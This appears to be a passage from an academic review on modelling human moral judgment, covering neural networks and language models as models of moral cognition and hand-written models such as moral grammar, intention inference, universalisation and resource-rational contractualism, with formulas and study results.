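A predictor only has to be accurate on cases outside its training data. A hospital could use one, without caring how it worked, to forecast how the public would react to a new rule for allocating ventilators. The philosopher Robert Cummins illustrated the difference between prediction and explanation with the tides, which people could predict from tables long before anyone could explain them. Researchers should compare a predictor's score with the noise ceiling and test the predictor on cases that differ from the training cases as much as future cases are likely to.

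Ong uses the term "existence proof" for a demonstration that some learner can acquire a capacity from given data. In one example from the review, researchers trained a network on several months of video and sound from a camera on a single infant's head. They found evidence that the network could begin to connect words with things through statistical learning alone. When a model succeeds, we learn that its learning method and data were sufficient, though children may learn in some other way. Failure is only weak evidence that the data are insufficient, because a better model may succeed later.

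A moral existence proof might be a network that learned from examples to judge harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect. This would count against the claim that people must be born with the distinction. Researchers would need to know what was in the training data and show that it resembled what a child encounters. Most language models are poorly suited to this because their training data contain far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and companies often keep the contents secret. Such a proof would not settle whether children could in fact learn moral rules from experience.

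A stronger claim, about mechanism, is that parts of the network correspond to parts of the mind, and that the network reaches a verdict through something like the same steps as a person. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, treat human-level performance as only the starting point for such a claim. The network must then account in detail for how behaviour varies across conditions.

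### Moral knowledge as learned prototypes

Philosophers made claims of this kind about morality well before modern deep learning. Paul Churchland's *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995) describes moral knowledge as a set of learned prototypes. When a network processes a case, each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) takes some value. If we treat these values as coordinates, each case is a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. Training rearranges the points so that cases that call for the same response lie close together. The centre of such a cluster is a prototype, for instance of cruelty or a broken promise. On this view, seeing a new act as cruel consists of the brain placing it near the prototype of cruelty.

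Churchland thought that people acquire these prototypes through long experience with examples, and that the rules they recite are crude summaries of what they know. This would explain why so many participants in the study by Cushman and colleagues could not state the principle that their verdicts fitted. It could also explain some moral disagreements. In Churchland's example, two people agree on the biological facts about an early fetus, but one matches it to the prototype of a person and the other to the prototype of an unwelcome growth.

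Comparing a case with prototypes sounds quite different from applying a rule, but the two can be impossible to distinguish from verdicts alone. Suppose a judge describes each act by its degree of harm, h, and its degree of intent, i, both from 0 to 1. The prototype of a wrong act is at (1, 1) and the prototype of an innocent one is at (0, 0). The judge condemns an act if it is closer to the first, which means that

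(1 − h)² + (1 − i)² < h² + i²

Expanding the brackets and cancelling leaves h + i > 1. So a judge who compares cases with these prototypes gives the same verdicts as one who adds harm and intent and condemns any act that scores more than 1. That second method is a version of Procedure A with equal weights. A realistic network would have many more dimensions and prototypes and could produce much more complicated boundaries, but a sufficiently complicated rule could produce them too.

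The philosopher Jonathan Dancy suggested that people could learn and reason about morality without principles, and that neural networks might help to show how. Marcello Guarini explored this idea in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained a small network on short descriptions of cases, labelled acceptable or unacceptable, in which one person killed another or let them die. The descriptions included motives and consequences. The network could then classify new cases without any explicit principle, and Guarini concluded that some non-trivial classification may be possible this way. But people also reconsider their verdicts, for instance when they notice they have treated two similar cases differently, and he argued that principles best explain this.

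Guarini's result is a reasonable but modest existence proof, because the descriptions already singled out the features that mattered. It is much weaker evidence about how people make moral judgments, since a network can sort cases correctly in ways that no person does. Guarini's conclusion about reclassification also limits Churchland's account. Even if prototypes produce people's first verdicts, revising those verdicts may involve something else.

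### What matching verdicts can establish

Underdetermination is a more serious problem for learned models than for most hand-written ones. Ordinary training adjusts a network only according to its outputs, so it doesn't favour the mechanism people use over others that would fit equally well. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019) notes that even a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, given enough units. Some network would therefore have fitted the data whatever mechanism in the mind produced them.

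For example, a single artificial unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold is already a version of Procedure A. If a judge used Procedure B, a researcher could train this unit on the judge's verdicts in the original four cases, and it would match all four while using the wrong procedure.

The cases in which harm and intent vary by degree would expose the mistake. B applies the same cut-off for intent whether the harm is 1 or 2. A single unit can only do this if it gives harm no weight, but then it also returns "wrong" when there is intent without harm. A slightly larger network can match B's verdicts even in these cases. One hidden unit detects whether intent is above the cut-off, another detects whether there is any harm, and the output unit returns "wrong" only if both are active. This network gives the same verdicts as B but follows different steps, because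 it checks for harm and intent at the same time, while B checks for intent first and sometimes stops there.

But Ma and Peters argue that the simpler a task is, the more ways there are to solve it, so a network that has to handle a wide range of realistic situations can use fewer solutions.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to the way researchers reason from a match to a mechanism. They find the following argument, often implicit, in work that compares networks with brains and behaviour:

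1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then it does what people do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
3. Therefore, it does what people do.

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think nobody would accept the first premise if it were spelled out. Researchers are entitled to assume only the converse, that a model which does what people do will correlate with their data. With that premise in place of the first, the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

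Their main illustration is a pair of clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a digital circuit. Both tell the time, but opening one doesn't show how the other works. They also complain that researchers apply the first premise selectively. If a match showed that a network did what people do, a network that plainly doesn't should fail to match. Yet when tiny changes to a picture of a panda make a network classify it as a gibbon, researchers usually conclude that the network needs adjusting.

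Guest and Martin are right about the logic, but most scientific evidence would fail the same test, because successful predictions never prove a theory deductively. They say they do not advocate applying deductive rules to inductive problems. A match can still raise our confidence in a model, and how much it should do so depends on how likely a model with the wrong mechanism would be to match as well.

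Suppose we are 10% confident that a network shares people's mechanism for moral judgment, and that it has a 95% chance of matching their verdicts if it does. If a network with a different mechanism would also have an 80% chance of matching, because its designers trained it to, then a match raises our confidence only to about 12%. If that chance were only 10%, a match would raise our confidence to about 51%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a high correlation can be weak evidence, and why an experiment that networks with different mechanisms would probably fail can provide much stronger evidence.

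### A proof about learning from human data

A more ambitious objection is that machine learning could never produce a human-like system in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so quickly as situations become more complex that no realistic amount would be enough. They regard existing AI systems as "decoys" that resemble human minds only superficially.

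The proof concerns a task called AI-by-Learning. An engineer can sample situations paired with what people did in them, and has to find a program, below some maximum length, that behaves in a human-like way. The standard is very low. Let B be the set of possible behaviours, and let Bₛ be the set of behaviours that would count as human-like in situation s. The program A has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

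The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a margin that may shrink, but not too quickly, as situations become more complex. If two out of ten possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The engineer's method also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already regarded as intractable. It involves strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to decide which is true. Someone with an efficient method for AI-by-Learning could apply it to the strings. If it found a program that beat chance, the first possibility would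 be true, and otherwise the second would be. So an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is supposed to be impossible.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, identifies a gap in this argument. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern, but human behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. A method might learn human behaviour efficiently but fail on arbitrary strings, and so not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof works only if the method has to succeed on every possible distribution of data, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no efficient method can learn every function from examples.

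Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would also apply to classifying photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. It would then show that networks can't learn this task, but they have been doing it since 2012.

This objection seems correct. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is among the hard cases, while taking into account that some learning methods suit some kinds of data especially well. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable. Networks that predict verdicts on short vignettes also don't refute van Rooij and colleagues, whose claim is about what happens as situations become more complex.

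Even a repaired proof might not matter much to moral psychologists, because it would apply to systems meant to reproduce human cognition in general. A psychologist modeling how people blame one another for accidents needs a far more limited model. Van Rooij and colleagues still want cognitive scientists to use AI as a source of concepts, formal models, proofs and simulations for building theories.

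### Learning from people's written judgments

Language models are a harder case because their training text is full of people's moral verdicts and the reasons people gave for them. A model can learn to reproduce these verdicts without carrying out the process that led people to them, just as someone who had memorised the answers to a thousand multiplication problems could get them all right without knowing how to multiply. So when a language model agrees with people about a well-known case, the agreement may come from what they wrote and be no evidence of how they think.

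The training text probably contains the trolley cases, decades of philosophical argument about them, and psychology papers reporting what percentage of participants accepted each act. Ong describes a similar problem with a famous question about a woman called Linda. Many people judge it more probable that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3, an early language model, made the same mistake. It may have used the same mental shortcut as people, or it may have learned the answer from one of the many discussions of Linda. In some of the studies Ong reviews, trivial changes such as new names or a different word order made models fail at a task, as one would expect if they had memorised the answers.

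Training a language model on people's justifications doesn't ensure that it reaches moral verdicts the way they do. If Haidt is right that moral reasoning mostly comes after the verdict, the reasons people write down are a poor record of how they reached it. A model that learned to give similar reasons would be imitating their explanations, which may have little to do with the process that produced the verdict.

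Developers' later training adds another complication. Ong warns that the safeguards companies build into their models may push moral judgments towards a particular view, and that outsiders usually can't tell which behaviour comes from the training text and which from the company. For example, GPT models asked for a sad first-person story tended to add a happy ending or a moral. It is also unclear whose judgment a language model would model, since its answers may average over many writers and match no individual's way of judging.

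Most existing tests of language models were not designed to deal with these problems. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one examined the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 33 asked for justifications. Sixty-six used fixed test cases, which later models may have encountered in training. The survey found only one paper that required models to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information.

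The training-text problem is most serious for familiar cases. A model can't rely on memory alone to judge a story that is new in the relevant respects, so if it reliably agrees with people about such stories, it must be computing something from their content. The best way to predict what people will write about an act may even be to represent what they pay attention to, such as harm and intent. But this hasn't been shown, and the model could instead rely on combinations of words that merely tend to accompany condemnation. For new cases, then, the problem becomes the ordinary one of underdetermination, since different computations could produce the same verdicts.

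### The facsimile problem

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues used the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that models imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. They distinguish moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing those outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model could perform very well without being morally competent.

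Later papers describe the problem in slightly different ways. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) emphasises that a model may copy the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. The contrast between reasoning and reproduction matters more to psychologists, because people's moral judgments can also be unstable, which makes unstable answers weaker evidence that a model works differently from a person.

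Haas and colleagues recommend tests built from questions that models have not seen, including some designed to mislead them. Joshua May, a co-author, described the approach to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party. The day of the week on which the lie is told makes no difference. Testers could vary many such details and check whether a model's answers change only when a morally relevant detail does. They would also vary the format, because some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

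These tests would help to rule out memorisation, but they measure how well a model reasons, while a psychologist wants to know whether it reasons as people do. If people's verdicts depended slightly on some detail that ought to be irrelevant, a model that ignored the detail would do better on a test of competence but would be a worse model of people. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) use an ethicist's standard to assess how models identify and weigh morally relevant features, which is a sensible way to test competence. A psychologist would need to compare the models with ordinary people, including people who reason badly.

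### What networks can contribute despite these objections

Defenders of networks can accept much of this criticism and still find networks useful. Storrs and Kriegeskorte argue that researchers can properly test a theory of cognition only by building the system it describes at a realistic scale and seeing whether it works. A network that implements a theory of moral judgment also has to give a definite response to every story, which is the kind of precision Awad and colleagues want.

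Researchers can also do things to networks that they could never do to people. Storrs and Kriegeskorte list stopping and restarting a network, retraining it in a different environment, removing and restoring any combination of its parts, and recording every unit's response to millions of inputs. A moral psychologist could train one language model on ordinary text and another on text with all discussion of blame taken out, then see which distinctions between acts the second model still makes. This would directly address the training-text problem, although filtering that much text thoroughly would be difficult.

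A common complaint is that this only replaces one black box, the mind, with another. Ma and Peters concede that networks are harder to interpret than hand-written models, which typically have fewer than 20 adjustable numbers. But hand-written models usually depend on a researcher to reduce each situation to a few features, and they may not extend to more complex tasks. A network can find a solution the researcher would not have thought of, which may then inspire a simpler model. In *Deep Neural Networks as Scientific Models* (2019), Radoslaw Cichy and Daniel Kaiser similarly argue that networks are valuable for exploration as well as for prediction and explanation. A network used to explore can be a useful source of hypotheses even if it turns out to work quite differently from the mind.

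Small models have a weakness too. In *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Andrew Lampinen warns that the best solution to a toy problem may not be the best one at scale, especially if a researcher designed the problem to illustrate a favourite theory. Lampinen and Wilka Carvalho develop the argument in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which recommends more naturalistic experiments and models that can handle them. The warning applies to much of moral psychology. If every vignette varies only harm and intent, a model with just those two variables will look good even if people consider other factors in daily life.

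The philosopher Cameron Buckner replies more directly to the claim that networks and brains have different mechanisms. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), he argues that image-recognition networks share a mechanism with the visual cortex at an abstract level. Both repeatedly detect combinations of features and then discard variation that doesn't matter, such as an object's exact position.

Guest and Martin's clocks illustrate the same point. A clockwork clock has a wheel that swings back and forth at a steady rate and gears that count the swings. A typical digital clock has a vibrating crystal and a circuit that counts the vibrations. Their parts are different, but both keep time by counting regular oscillations, so in Marr's terms they arguably share an algorithm. Someone who understood one clock would have a good hypothesis about how the other works, but they would have to look for an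 oscillator and a counter in the second clock to confirm it, because the matching faces are not enough evidence.

An abstract match also has to be specific enough to exclude something. Guest and Martin note that networks and brains both transform their inputs nonlinearly, but this is true of everything the brain does, so it explains nothing in particular. Saying that a model and a person "both combine information about harm and intent" would be nearly as uninformative, because procedures A and B both do that. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) argue more broadly that reverse-engineering a manufactured substance and reverse-engineering a computer are different and incompatible procedures, so success with one gives no assurance about the other. Their argument is a reason for researchers to specify which parts or steps they hope to find before they start looking.

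### Tests for a claim about mechanism

If the aim is to explain how people judge, a learned model should pass at least four tests.

1. Its proponents should state which parts of the model correspond to which parts of the mind. They might propose, for example, that one group of units represents whether the agent intended the harm and that a later layer combines this with the outcome. They should also say which parts correspond to nothing. Otherwise they can dismiss any mismatch as a detail that was never part of the theory.

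2. The model should make new predictions that could fail, preferably ones that rival models do not share. Storrs and Kriegeskorte suggest that if two images produce identical responses in a model of vision, they should look identical to people. A moral version would search for very different stories that the model represents in the same way, and check whether people judge them alike. Simple rivals belong in the comparison, because even untrained networks with random weights can predict some brain activity.

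3. The model should make human-like errors on individual cases. In one study that Storrs and Kriegeskorte describe, networks predicted which categories of object people and monkeys would confuse but not which particular images. Without a ground truth for moral verdicts, an error would have to mean something like a hurried answer that the same person rejects on reflection. Ma and Peters recommend also using response times and the course of learning, which researchers often neglect. With a language model, the errors should be ones that its training text is unlikely to describe.

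4. Interventions should have matching effects on the model and on people. If certain units are supposed to represent intent, disabling them should make the model more lenient towards failed attempts to cause harm and harsher towards accidents. People should change in the same way when something, such as a distracting task, prevents them from taking intent into account. Two systems that merely happen to give the same verdicts would have no particular reason to go wrong in the same way.

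## Experiments that test models written by hand

The mechanism of a hand-written model is known because a researcher chose every variable and step. Experiments must still test whether people's moral judgments depend on those variables in the way the model specifies.

The usual experiment starts with a model, a formula that turns facts about an act into a verdict or into the probability that a person will reach that verdict. Researchers write vignettes in which those facts vary and calculate what the model and its rivals predict for each. Then they collect people's judgments and see which model's predictions come closest. Vignettes are most useful when the models' predictions differ, since nearly every theory predicts that people will condemn a worse harm more severely. *Modeling Morality in 3-D* proposes running such comparisons on people's own moral choices, their judgments and their inferences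 to find out whether common computations underlie all three.

### Parsing a story like a sentence

Mikhail's moral grammar takes its name from a comparison with language. Fluent speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rule. Mikhail thinks people judge acts similarly, by breaking an event into parts and applying rules they cannot state. He also holds that this grammar is innate, but the model could be right about how adults judge acts even if they learned the whole grammar.

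Munneke and Szymanik (2015), in *A Non-monotonic Extension of Universal Moral Grammar Theory*, describe five stages in the model. In the footbridge case they would go roughly like this:

1. Temporal structure: the reader puts the events in order. A bystander pushes a man, he falls, the train hits him, the train stops, and five people survive.
2. Causal structure: the reader works out who did what to whom, and with what result.
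3. Moral structure: the reader labels the effects as good, bad or neutral. The man's death is bad and the survival of the five is good.
4. Intentional structure: the reader decides which effects the agent intended and which the agent merely foresaw. The train has to hit the man for the rescue to work, so the agent intends the collision as a means. In the switch case, the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty, so the collision is a side effect.
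5. Deontic structure: the reader applies moral rules to the result and derives whether the act is permissible.

According to Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007), tacit knowledge of two legal rules can explain a very large class of trolley cases. One is the doctrine of double effect. The other prohibits intentional battery, which Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, defines by a list of elements:

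harmful battery = act + intent to make harmful or offensive contact + harmful contact + no consent + no privilege

"Privilege" covers justifications such as self-defence. The push off the footbridge has all five elements, because under the doctrine of double effect the rescue can't justify a harm used to achieve it. Flipping the switch also leads to harmful contact, but the bystander doesn't intend that contact, so one element is missing.

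Mikhail used this definition to reinterpret a set of brain-scanning experiments. Greene and colleagues had found that 25 "personal" dilemmas activated regions associated with emotion, and concluded that emotion drives people's verdicts on them. Mikhail went through the dilemmas as a lawyer would and found that 22 described battery or murder, two described rape or sexual assault, and one described a failure to rescue. In his view, the mind has to classify an act as battery before it can react emotionally to it. His criticism of the dilemmas is fair, because violence and emotion nearly always went together in them. That overlap also means the dilemmas can't show whether people classified the act before they reacted to it.

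The grammar's rules return "permissible" or "forbidden", so it can predict that people will judge one loop case more harshly than another, but not how much more harshly. It also contains only what Mikhail thought to include. Mikhail's early work used a shorter definition of battery, and later work added that the contact must be harmful and must come from an act rather than an omission.

Munneke and Szymanik object to the logic of the rules. In Mikhail's version, an act has a moral status if and only if it has certain features, which leaves little room for people to revise a judgment. People who hear that a burglar robbed a pharmacy will condemn him, but many will change their minds when they learn that he stole the only medicine that could save his wife. Munneke and Szymanik therefore add a condition to each rule. A bad act is impermissible unless there is an excuse, and people assume there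 is none until they learn of one.

Munneke and Szymanik tested the idea on a puzzle discovered by Knobe. When a company chairman approves a profitable programme without caring that it will harm the environment, people tend to say that he harmed it intentionally. Munneke and Szymanik suggest that a lack of intention would be an excuse, and that people who condemn the chairman refuse to grant it. In their experiment with 241 Americans, the programme would either destroy one tree or severely damage the environment. On average, participants rated how far the agent intended the harm at 73 out of 100 for the tree and 80 for the severe damage. The correlation between these ratings and ratings of immorality was 0.28, so either one accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other.

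That is weak support, and many other theories would predict a small positive correlation. A general exception for excuses can also fit almost any verdict unless someone lists the excuses in advance. Whether the agent cared about the damage made no detectable difference, although Munneke and Szymanik had thought not caring might make the act worse. If their explanation is right, it is also a problem for Mikhail's sequence, because condemnation at the fifth stage would change the intention assigned at the fourth.

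### Working out what an agent intended

The fourth stage needs a method for telling intended effects from side effects. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person getting up from a chair. We would blame them more if they meant to hit the person than if they were only eager to answer a question, but the movement could look the same in both cases.

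In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) present a model that calculates whether an agent intended an outcome. They represent a situation as an influence diagram, a chart with boxes for the agent's decisions, the events that follow, and the value the agent places on the results. In the model, the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value. The model then deletes the outcome from the diagram and recalculates the best plan. The outcome counts as intended if the best plan changes, and as a side effect if it stays the same.

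Suppose the agent in the switch case counts each life saved as 1 and each life lost as −1, and throwing the switch takes a little effort. Before subtracting that effort, throwing the switch is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If the man on the side track would not die, throwing it would be worth 5, and the agent would still do it, so his death is a side effect. If the five people were not on the main track, throwing it would be worth −1, and the agent would leave the switch alone, so saving them is intended.

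We can apply the same test to the loop case, where the train must hit the man to stop. The plan still works if we delete his death but keep the collision, whereas deleting the collision lets the train continue and kill the five. So the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. Mikhail's definition of battery requires such intended contact, and that intention would explain why people judge the loop case more harshly than the ordinary switch case.

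The calculation covers whole plans rather than single acts. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagine a train heading toward one person. One switch can send it onto a side track with five people, and a second switch can send it from there onto an empty track. Although the first switch sends the train toward more people, throwing it seems permissible if the agent also intends to throw the second. The researchers left this case for future experiments.

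An observer usually doesn't know how much an agent values each life, so the model has to infer it. It generates many possible agents with different desires, works out what each would do, and keeps only those who would have acted as the real agent did. In the fitted model, 10% of the possible agents want to kill as many people as possible. If the real agent diverts a train from one person towards five, most of the remaining possible agents are murderous, because a well-meaning agent would not usually do that. If the real agent diverts it from five people towards one, most of those remaining are well-meaning, because an agent who wanted to kill as many people as possible would have left the switch alone.

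The final step converts these inferences into a verdict. Let h be the inferred probability that the agent intended harm, and d the number of lives saved minus the number lost. With the published settings, the probability that a person calls the act permissible is

0.8 × S(7(0.3 − h)) + 0.2 × S(0.3d)

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If d is 4 and h is 0.2, the answer is 69%. If h rises to 0.5 and the number of lives stays the same, it falls to 31%.

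Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people online about 11 arrangements of a main track and a side track, with one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother, on each. In every story in the analysis, the agent threw the switch. Participants found this more permissible when it saved more lives and less permissible when it killed the brother. They found saving the brother less acceptable when more strangers died for him. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers when it used five adjustable numbers, and 0.95 when it used three. One of those numbers sets how much a brother counts to an agent who favours loved ones, which is as much as 30 strangers.

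These correlations are very high, but the model's adjustable numbers were fitted to the same answers, so the correlations don't show how well the model would predict new cases. The paper also plots two simpler models, one using only intention and the other only the number of lives, but it gives a correlation only for the full model. More importantly, all 11 arrangements used the ordinary side track. The experiment therefore tested whether people infer an agent's desires the way the model does, but it didn't test the distinction between means and side effects. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings about the loop case for that distinction.

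### What if everyone felt free to do it?

A single vote almost never changes a national election, so neither intention nor actual harm explains why people think they ought to vote. Many people would explain it by asking, "What if nobody voted?" Awad and colleagues used this kind of reasoning as an example of a moral procedure that a computer could follow. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether people follow this procedure.

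They focused on threshold problems, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. Suppose a powerful new fishing hook goes on sale at a lake. One person can use it to catch more fish without harming anyone else, but if too many people use it, the fish die out.

Taken literally, "What if everyone did that?" would make it wrong to become a dentist, because a society made up entirely of dentists would collapse. Levine and colleagues propose that people instead ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Most people feel free to become dentists and don't want to. What matters, then, is the number of people who would do the act if they thought it permissible, nᵢ. The model compares the total welfare if all of them act, U(nᵢ), with the total welfare if nobody does, U(0):

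P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

The number τ sets how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgment, and β sets how lenient people are when there is no difference.

Suppose the lake can support seven new hooks but an eighth would destroy the fishery, so U is 0 for up to seven users and −1 for more than seven. With τ at 3 and β at −1.5, if three people are interested, the exponent is 3 × (0 − 0) − 1.5 = −1.5, and the chance that someone calls the act acceptable is 82%. If ten are interested, the exponent is 3 × (0 + 1) − 1.5 = 1.5, and the chance falls to 18%. In both versions of the story, nobody else will actually use the hook.

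The table compares these predictions with those of two rival models that use the same invented numbers. The "actual outcome" model calculates what difference one more user makes, given that nobody else is using the hook. The "pessimistic" model does the same calculation but assumes that everyone interested will go ahead.

| People interested | Universalisation | Actual outcome | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
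| 3 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 7 | 82% | 82% | 18% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% | 82% |

The pessimistic model predicts disapproval only near the threshold, where one more user could tip the balance. Beyond it, the fish are doomed anyway.

Levine and colleagues first asked whether people accept the reasoning when they see it. They had 150 adults read 12 stories about wrongdoing and say which of four explanations were convincing. For threshold problems, participants accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses, compared with 32% for unfairness and 20% for harm.

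Those answers were about justifications, so the second study examined verdicts. In one experiment, 608 participants judged John, who wants to use the new hook. In one version, none of the 19 other holidaymakers wanted to use it, and in the other, all of them did but held back because they worried about the fish. In the first version, 76% of participants found John's act acceptable, compared with 44% in the second.

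People might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a social norm against the hook. In a follow-up with 250 participants, the others always held back out of loyalty to traditional fishing and didn't know that the hook might endanger the fish. When the fish would die out if more than five people used the hook, 51% of participants found John's act acceptable. When any number of people could use it safely, 93% did. A model that counts only how many people observe a norm can't explain that difference.

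In the third study, 556 participants judged either a fishing story or one in which John runs a tour boat. A new motor oil would increase his profits, but the fish would die if many people used it. This wouldn't hurt John, because he doesn't fish. Even so, acceptance of his using the oil fell from 71% when few others were interested in it to 42% when many were, much as it did in the fishing story. Participants seem to have considered the effects on everyone rather than on John alone.

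The fourth study tested the formula's numerical predictions. Each of its 350 participants judged the fishing story with six different numbers of interested people. For some participants, the damage began above four users and was complete at seven, and for others it ran from ten to thirteen. Average acceptance dropped most sharply where the number of interested people crossed the version's threshold. But only 27% of participants changed their answer with the number of interested people, while 55% always found the act acceptable and 18% never did.

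Levine and colleagues fitted two versions of the formula to that last group, about 95 people. One used idealised values of U like those above, and the other used separate participants' ratings of how much better or worse off the fishermen would be. On the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit on which lower scores are better, the idealised version scored 621 and the ratings version scored 609. Since both have two adjustable numbers, the data are about 400 times as likely under the ratings version. This is good evidence that people's own sense of the consequences matters, but both versions assume universalisation, so the comparison doesn't test it against a rival theory. Also, because the group included only people whose answers varied, the number of interested people was certain to seem to matter to them, although their answers did not have to change at the threshold.

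The last study included 191 children aged four to eleven, recruited on Boston Common, and 201 adults. In one story, Jimmy wants a rock for his collection from a path that other children walk on. Children were more likely to say it was "okay" to take one when only Jimmy wanted a rock than when everyone wanted one but had decided not to take any. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had argued that this kind of reasoning appears only in adults, usually after philosophical training, but the effect showed no sign of changing with age. The evidence is modest. About 79% of the children who heard both stories gave the same answer to each, and of the 37 who didn't, 26 changed in the predicted direction. The children also never heard a version without a threshold, so a social norm could explain their answers.

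Another possible rival, which Levine and colleagues didn't formalise, is an objection to free-riding. John takes advantage of the others if everyone wants the hook and the lake survives only because the others hold back, but not if nobody else is interested. In the fishing stories, this account predicts much the same verdicts as universalisation. When a separate group considered why John's act was wrong, 56% accepted unfairness as a reason, while 86% accepted universalisation. The tour boat story counts against the simplest version of the account, because John's profits there don't depend on what the fishermen do. But people may still think it unfair for John to take a liberty that everyone else has given up.

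Another reason for caution is that the researchers excluded 394 of the 1,000 people they recruited for the first fishing experiment, and half of the 700 in the fourth study, for failing control questions. Some of these questions checked whether participants believed that nobody else would use the hook. The exclusions were necessary to test the theory, but people who doubt such assurances may judge differently, and in real life that doubt is often reasonable.

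### When people do the harder calculation

If some people universalise and others don't, or the same person does so only sometimes, a complete model has to explain how people choose a method. According to resource-rational contractualism, they use an easy method, such as following a rule, unless a better decision would be worth the extra effort. They should therefore use harder methods more often when more is at stake.

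In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues tested this with 200 participants, who each read one of two dilemmas in either a low-stakes or a high-stakes version. In the triage dilemma, ten patients are waiting at an urgent care clinic, and the rule is first come, first served. The first patient never has the most severe symptoms, so anyone who compares the patients' needs has a reason to break the rule. Symptoms ranged from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version, but the difference in severity between the first patient and the sickest was the same in both.

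In the other dilemma, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to paint the front doors of Hank's ten neighbours blue. The rule is not to interfere with other people's property. The alternative, which takes more mental effort, is virtual bargaining, in which a person imagines what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. Hank might reasonably think his neighbours would agree in return for a share of the money. The stranger offers $50,000 in the low-stakes version and $5 million in the high-stakes one.

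The table shows average ratings from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

| Judgment | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient first | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Paint the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 |

All four differences were in the predicted direction, though the difference for turning the stranger away only just reached significance in a one-sided test. Wu and colleagues predicted the directions of the differences but not their sizes, so this was a less demanding test than the fourth study of universalisation.

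People could also produce these results without switching methods. Suppose they always weigh the benefit of breaking a rule against a fixed penalty of 3 points. They would approve of breaking the rule for a benefit of 5 but not for a benefit of 2, so their verdicts would change with the stakes even though the calculation stayed the same. In the triage dilemma, the gap in severity was constant on the researchers' scale, but a delay could harm someone with severe symptoms more than someone with moderate ones. Under threshold deontology, a philosophical theory of this general kind, a rule holds until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough. Wu and colleagues note that the theory doesn't cover bargaining, and they suggest further tests that limit people's time or encourage them to think for longer. Such tests could separate the two explanations because they would change how much effort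 people put in without changing the consequences in the story.

Wu and colleagues found more specific evidence of bargaining when they asked how much Hank should pay his neighbours if he accepted. With $5 million on offer, answers clustered around half the money, or $250,000 for each neighbour. With $50,000 on offer, answers did not cluster around half, and more people suggested small sums that would roughly pay for the damage. Parties bargaining on equal terms over a windfall might split it equally, but equal division is also a very simple rule that someone could apply without imagining any negotiation.

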